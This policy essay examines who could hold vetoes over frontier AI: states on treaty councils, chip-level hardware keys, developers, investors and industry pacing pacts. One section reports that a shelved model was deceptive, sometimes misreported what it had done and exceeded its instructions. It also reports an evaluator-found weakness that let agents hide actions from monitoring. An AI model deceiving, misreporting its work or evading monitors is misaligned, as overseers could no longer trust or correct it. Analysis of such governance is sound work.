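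Because the council decides by consensus, the limit that applies when its members disagree is very important. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after two years a training run at the legal limit would produce a model that had previously needed nine times as much computing. If the United States or China vetoed a lower limit, it would therefore be allowing more dangerous models without any change to the agreement. The draft also restricts AI research, partly to slow the fall in computing needed. The technical body's director could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both council members approved it.

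Inspections of suspected secret sites would also need consensus, so each of the two powers could refuse one on its own territory. To compensate, the draft would require members to protect whistleblowers and not interfere with one another's satellites, and the two powers would run their own intelligence efforts.

Scher and colleagues also let a state bypass the veto if it has credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence. It may then take "Protective Actions", from cyberattacks to military strikes as a last resort, without the council's permission. The council would review them afterwards. If a finding against an attacker required consensus, the United States or China could block criticism of its own strike. The draft thus combines an agreement between two equals with the threat of sabotage that deterrence theorists expect to arise even without a treaty.

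### Permission through chips

Belfield's plan for national regulators and an international agency puts the main pressure on states earlier, when they want to buy chips. Under its Secure Chips Agreement, the agency would have to certify a country's regulation before that country could import the most advanced chips. The plan also includes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, which could carry out the largest training runs in secure facilities.

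The most important vote in this design is on certificates. If the agency copied the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose 35-member board takes most decisions by majority, no country would have a veto over another's certificate. But the governments that control the chip supply would have a veto in practice, because a certificate would not oblige anyone to sell. The agreement would be much fairer to buyers if suppliers also promised to license sales to every certified country.

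Chips could also enforce a vote directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks what the chip does. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the chip. The second processor could enforce shared rules or, if governments thought milder measures were not enough, block a large training run until several states had approved it.

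Suppose the United States, China and the EU each have a digital key. If a run needs all three keys, each of them has a veto. If any two keys are enough, none of them has a veto, so the United States and the EU could approve a run that China opposed. This works like a voting threshold on a council, except that a state that loses the vote cannot simply ignore the result on chips that contain the device.

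The chips would also stop working without regular updates, perhaps every three months. If every update needed all three keys, a state could shut down the world's controlled chips by withholding its signature, so a veto over rules would become a veto over nearly all activity. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider extending an update's life when states disagree and keeping a basic set of rules as a fallback. These measures would protect a hospital that relies on the chips, but they would also let a state keep the old rules by blocking new ones.

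Rivals would have to trust the device. One solution is to have two blocs each supply a processor and make the chip lock if the processors disagree, so that neither bloc needs to trust the other's work. Aarne and Petrie also distinguish shared rules, which bind all users equally, from discretionary powers, which let someone shut down a particular user's chips. Discretionary powers would be much more useful for punishing cheating, but also much easier to abuse.

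The hardware for enforcing a veto is not ready, and a country that makes its own chips could leave it out. Governments would also have to find and register the powerful chips already made without it. Hardware could make a veto quick and precise, but only after the chip-making states had agreed to one.

### Reasons for giving a state a veto

A large contributor can argue that whoever pays should decide. The IMF and Forethought's equity shares both work on this principle, and a government will put more money into a body that cannot spend it against its wishes. But the argument supports a say over money more than a say over safety. A state that pays for half of an inspection agency has a good claim to control the agency's budget, but a much weaker claim to stop its inspectors from entering an American or Chinese data centre.

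Contributions also change faster than voting shares. China produces about a sixth of the world's output but has only about 6% of the IMF's votes, and the United States can block any change to the shares. Members could solve this problem by recalculating the shares automatically every few years, provided no state could veto the formula.

A better reason for giving a state a veto is that the others may be unable to enforce a decision against it. The Security Council veto exists partly because punishing a great power could mean a world war, so the UN's founders thought it wiser to prevent the Council from ordering something that nobody could carry out. Similarly, if a majority ordered the United States or China to shut down its leading AI company, it would have no reliable way to enforce the order and would probably achieve nothing except that state's departure.

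The states best able to enforce limits on frontier AI are also the ones whose developers most need limits, and a veto lets those states exempt themselves. The UN Charter partly addresses this by requiring a state that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on settling it peacefully. But members have rarely applied the rule, and it doesn't cover votes on punishment.

An AI body could require a state to abstain from votes on its own developers. In the four-state example, if A abstained and the threshold were 65% of the remaining 60 votes, a decision would need 39. B could reach this with either C or D, but C and D together have only 35. The rule would therefore remove A's veto over its own case and give one to B, which may be A's main rival. A would have some reason to call that unfair, and the members could avoid giving B a veto by lowering the threshold for such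 votes.

A leading state could instead give a domestic body the veto. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a US government AGI project have a board of technical experts, with authority from Congress to refuse new training runs. Such a board could act without waiting for a foreign government, but other countries would have no seat on it, and Congress could abolish it at any time.

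If vetoes were based on exposure to harm, a very different list of states would hold them. If criminals used a stolen model to attack hospitals, a country with few security experts might suffer more than the country that built the model. By this standard, states with weak defences have as good a claim to a veto as the United States. But nearly every country could be a victim of a catastrophe, so the argument leads to a unanimity requirement, which would let any one government block any rule for reasons unrelated to safety.

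Affected states can have some influence without individual vetoes. Even if all five permanent members agree, a Security Council resolution needs four votes from the ten elected members, so any seven of those ten can block it. An AI body could similarly let a group of smaller states block a release, demand an inspection or delay a decision. Neither main proposal gives smaller states much power of this kind. Forethought admits that its founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible kind. Scher and colleagues keep their council small so that it can change the agreement quickly, which is the argument from decision costs.

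Probably the most persuasive reason to grant a veto is that a powerful state may refuse to join without one. At the 1945 conference that founded the UN, the American senator Tom Connally told delegates from smaller countries that if they defeated the veto, they would have torn up the Charter, and he tore up a copy in front of them. A body without the leading AI states could not stop the leading models, so a veto may be worth granting even if no state deserves one.

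This reason justifies only as much veto power as the state really needs to join. Governments exaggerate what they need, and other members have bargaining power too. Forethought suggests that allies form a coalition before they approach the United States, since some of them could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. The concession a state needs can also shrink over time. The UN's permanent members kept their vetoes after the circumstances of 1945 had passed, and a veto that expires unless the members renew it would avoid that.

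### A brake or a shield

All four reasons apply differently to a veto over activity, which can hold back risky models, and a veto over rules, which can protect the holder's own developers from new limits. MIRI's draft would give both vetoes to the United States, which could refuse to approve a Chinese training run of moderate size and could stop the council from lowering the limit for everyone.

Founders who worry mainly about dangerous models could require more votes to approve a large training run than to tighten limits. In the four-state example, a large run might need 85 votes and a stricter limit more than 50. A, B and C could then each block a large run, but no state could block a stricter limit alone, because B, C and D could pass one against A's wishes with 60 votes.

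State C might use its veto to block a useful medical model and protect one of its own companies. With three states able to refuse, many safe models would never get permission. To reduce these risks, the members could require the refusing state to give its reasons and let an independent panel lift the refusal after two months if the evidence did not support it.

Getting A to join would be harder, since it would give up the protection that a leading state usually wants most. One compromise would be to let a simple majority impose a limit for ninety days and require 65 votes to make it permanent. A could then veto any lasting restriction on its developers, but not an emergency stop.

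## Vetoes held by companies or shared among them

No group of states has yet adopted a veto of this kind, but companies already block releases, sales and uses of AI unilaterally. A developer can withhold its model or forbid certain government uses of it. Investors and business partners can restrain a developer, and suppliers of chips or cloud computing can cut off a customer.

### A developer's veto over its own release

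On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, as Rai writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). It also tended to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the release came days before the stock-market debut of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. OpenAI had set the standard that GPT-6.1 failed and also decided that GPT-6.2 was ready, so the veto, though real, lasted only as long as OpenAI wanted it to.

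The same is true of the company's written rules on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that GPT-6 Astra reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rules called for stronger safeguards but did not rule out a release, and OpenAI itself judged whether they were strong enough.

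Two outside safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had restarted training its most advanced models on 1 October, after a brief pause, and there is no sign that it needed the evaluators' approval.

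### Partners, investors and suppliers

A joint safety board is a weak check if only the people who want to launch can enforce its decisions. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor, shared a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve powerful models before either company released them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that in 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, reports that Altman told OpenAI's directors the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4 when it had approved only one.

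In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that if OpenAI declared it had built AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to confirm it. Microsoft wanted this because such a declaration could reduce its rights under their contract. The panel could reject the declaration but could not stop OpenAI from releasing the model. The declaration has mattered much less since April 2026, when the companies revised the contract so that OpenAI's payments no longer depend on its technical progress.

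Investors can also weaken restraint. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and any employees who followed. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. A board that tried to block a release could face the same threat, though OpenAI's directors had not been trying to do that.

How much a supplier's refusal achieves depends on whether the customer can go elsewhere. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out within days of its first article and planned to use Amazon instead. Microsoft could therefore only end its own part in the surveillance.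 Nvidia's decision to stop shipping H200 chips to China is a stronger veto because Chinese developers have no equally good supplier, though they can still smuggle chips or rent them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's contract with the US Defense Department, worth up to $200 million, barred the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Officials argued that a contractor should not decide what the armed forces may do within the law. Dario Amodei replied that current models are too unreliable for weapons that choose their own targets, and that the law does not yet account for what AI can infer from data the government can legally buy.

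Amodei refused to change the terms. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the "supply chain risk" label, which was meant to keep military contractors from using them too. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. In March a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order. Despite the dispute, White House officials met Anthropic and other AI companies on 3 December, according to CNA.

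Anthropic's veto covered only its own model, so the Pentagon could look for another supplier. Refusal by developers is a weakest-link good because it works only if every capable company refuses. The government can also make refusal expensive, as it did with the label.

### Proposals to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,300 signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories warned that AI systems that help build their successors could improve faster than people can understand or control them. They asked the US government to support international efforts to slow automated AI development, but did not say how this would work. They also described "intense competitive pressure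 not to unilaterally slow", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, then coordinate with one another on the pace of progress, and that governments eventually cooperate worldwide. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that the evaluators would have the same access as employees to internal systems, training and safety practices. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

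Altman agreed the same day and promised OpenAI would give evaluators similar access, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed in public. Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic. He implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

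Two broader sets of promises followed. Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, and nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November.

| Arrangement | Outside check | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | None specified | Nobody new |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Independent staff inside the company | The developer |
| Amodei's coordination among developers | Not settled | Not settled |
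| White House accord | An external auditor | The developer, perhaps through its board |
| Paris Declaration | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | The developer |

Under the White House accord, each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and an independent committee of its board. Law firms describe the committee's role differently. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a committee that oversees the work and receives reports, while Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says it would also "enforce remediation". If Baker Botts is right, a committee might delay a release until engineers fixed a fault. But its members would be the company's own directors, and nobody outside the company could make them act, because the accord has no formal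 enforcement. The companies agreed in December to aim for a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits developers to mechanisms for shutting down models "during training and internal use". Its signatories include Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the governments of Britain, France and Japan, but not the governments of the United States or China. The commitment addresses a gap in American, European and Chinese release rules, which barely cover unreleased models, but each developer would control its own shutdown mechanism.

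### Why a pact needs someone outside it

Suppose four developers agree to hold back their next models for a year, and each earns 10 if all of them keep the agreement. A developer that releases early earns 22, partly by taking the others' customers, so each is tempted by a gain of 12. An outsider could remove the temptation with a fine. The fine must be above 15 if the outsider catches 80% of cheats, and above 30 if it catches only 40%.

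Embedded evaluators would make detection more likely, but without a penalty, a member caught cheating would lose only its reputation. The four could threaten to abandon the pact if anyone cheats, but as in Eichengreen's model of exchange rates, the punishment would also hurt those imposing it. They could also write fines into a contract, but they would need a court to collect the money, and courts do not enforce agreements that break competition law.

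A pact among AI companies to slow development might well break antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and Holland & Knight warns that a pacing agreement can look like a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, arguing that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation. Much of the alleged agreement consists of chief executives publicly endorsing an essay, which may be hard to present as a binding deal. But the suit gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise against making a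 binding deal.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

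Some current and former antitrust officials think genuine safety cooperation is already legal. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites 2014 guidance that allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats. The guidance is a good precedent for warning a competitor about a jailbreak, but it does not settle whether competitors may agree on the pace of development or release dates. Those agreements, which would work as a shared veto, are therefore the part of a pact with the least legal protection. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such agreements needed special protection.

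Even a legal pact among American companies would leave out Chinese ones. Days before Amodei's essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Bessent dismissed a pause, saying "the Chinese won't pause". Tom's Hardware reports that China Daily called Amodei's plan a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The complaint is partly fair, because Amodei also wrote that he wanted to widen the American lead over China. According to the Center for American Progress, the US government has exempted Chinese open-weight models from its own voluntary review, so American developers would slow down while some competitors faced fewer checks in the same market.

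New companies are another problem. If the leading companies agree to stop advancing for a year, investors have more reason to fund a company that has not signed the agreement. The leaders would then want the newcomer either to join the agreement or to stay out of the market, and antitrust law is meant to prevent them from keeping it out. A regulator can apply the same limit to every company, as long as newcomers can find out what the limit is.

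### Whether the outsider must be one dominant state

A state can fine developers on its own territory without being dominant, so the harder problem is a developer whose government refuses to join. Suppose a fifth developer in such a country can also earn 22 by releasing early or 10 by waiting. If states that account for 60% of its sales refuse to admit unlicensed models, releasing early earns only 8.8, so it does better to wait. If they account for 40%, releasing early earns 13.2, so it goes ahead. To make waiting the better choice, the licensing states must account for about 55% of its sales, whether they are one large state or six smaller ones.

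Joint licensing by several states could therefore replace a dominant state if the developer cares about sales. It would do little to restrain a company that works mainly for its own country's army or gives its models away. The licensing states would also have to refuse models that their own companies badly wanted, and if a few states gave in, the others' refusals would no longer be enough.

Private institutions can do part of the outsider's work. Auditors can detect problems, but under the White House accord each developer hires its own, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models, so losing the certificate would be a real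 penalty. The bodies could also pass safety information between competitors, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly. But certification would be voluntary, so a developer willing to risk the lawsuits could release a model without it.

An insurer can refuse to cover a reckless developer, but this stops a release only if the law requires insurance, as American law does for nuclear power plants. An AI catastrophe could also cause larger losses than any insurer could pay, so premiums would not fully reflect the risk. Investors can withhold money, but most profit from a successful release. An investor with equal stakes in all the leading developers has less reason to want a race, since one company's gain is partly another's loss. But if such investors controlled the industry, consumers would have good reason to fear higher prices as well as slower releases. Insurers and certifiers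 depend on a government to make their refusals binding, but it need not be a dominant state's government.

### Ownership spread across countries

Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "open global investment" model, one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares around the world, including to governments that might otherwise be rivals. The host state, which he mostly assumes is the United States, would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell their shares. It would keep its ordinary power to regulate, so it could forbid a release or halt development until a company met its safety standards.

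Shareholders would not necessarily have much say. In one of Bostrom's examples, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000. If a company sold a million ordinary shares and its founders kept 2,000 founders' shares, the founders would hold 0.2% of the shares and two thirds of the votes. Bostrom would prefer votes, as well as shares, to be widely spread, but he also suggests reserving the shares with more votes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

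He argues that the model would still be fairer than an American government project, which would leave out about 96% of the world's population. He roughly compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. It would be about 0.96 for a project that all Americans owned equally, and he puts it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the current ownership of the world's shares. The lower figure supports his argument, but both indicate extreme inequality.

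Foreign shareholders could help remove directors who planned a reckless release, but they could not overrule the host state. If the United States repeated its June 2026 order, which cut off all foreign users of two models, these shareholders would keep their dividends but lose access to the product. Bostrom proposes putting some data centres in other countries, whose governments could seize them if the United States broke its promises. He also suggests hardware that a set number of parties could disable together, which would give other states a real veto. Without such measures, his model distributes profits much more widely than veto power. He accepts that China might build its own AGI even if it owned shares in an American company.

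### Objections to private vetoes

Nobody elected Amodei, and Pentagon officials objected to a company putting its own limits on lawful military operations. The lawyer for the subscribers who sued similarly objects to "private self-serving agreements" on AI safety. But a private veto is easiest to justify when it has the least power to block anything. Anthropic's refusal left the Pentagon free to hire OpenAI, which limited the damage if Anthropic was wrong. If the four leading developers agreed to delay a model that could help find new drugs, patients would have no alternative.

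Companies also have mixed motives. A developer that says it is delaying a model for safety may be hiding a product that doesn't work, and one that calls for a common pace may have the most to lose from competition. Outsiders can't easily tell, because the evidence is inside the company. If a single developer published its test results and reasons, outsiders could better judge its decision. A shared veto would need much more, including a way for newcomers to appeal and an end date.

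Governments should not necessarily be able to override every private refusal. If a state could compel developers to supply their models for any lawful use, it would remove one of the few checks on its own surveillance, and what is lawful may depend on statutes that Congress wrote long before such models existed. Congress could decide the question itself by passing a law on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. That law would bind the Pentagon whichever developer it used, while Anthropic's contract could cover only the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models.
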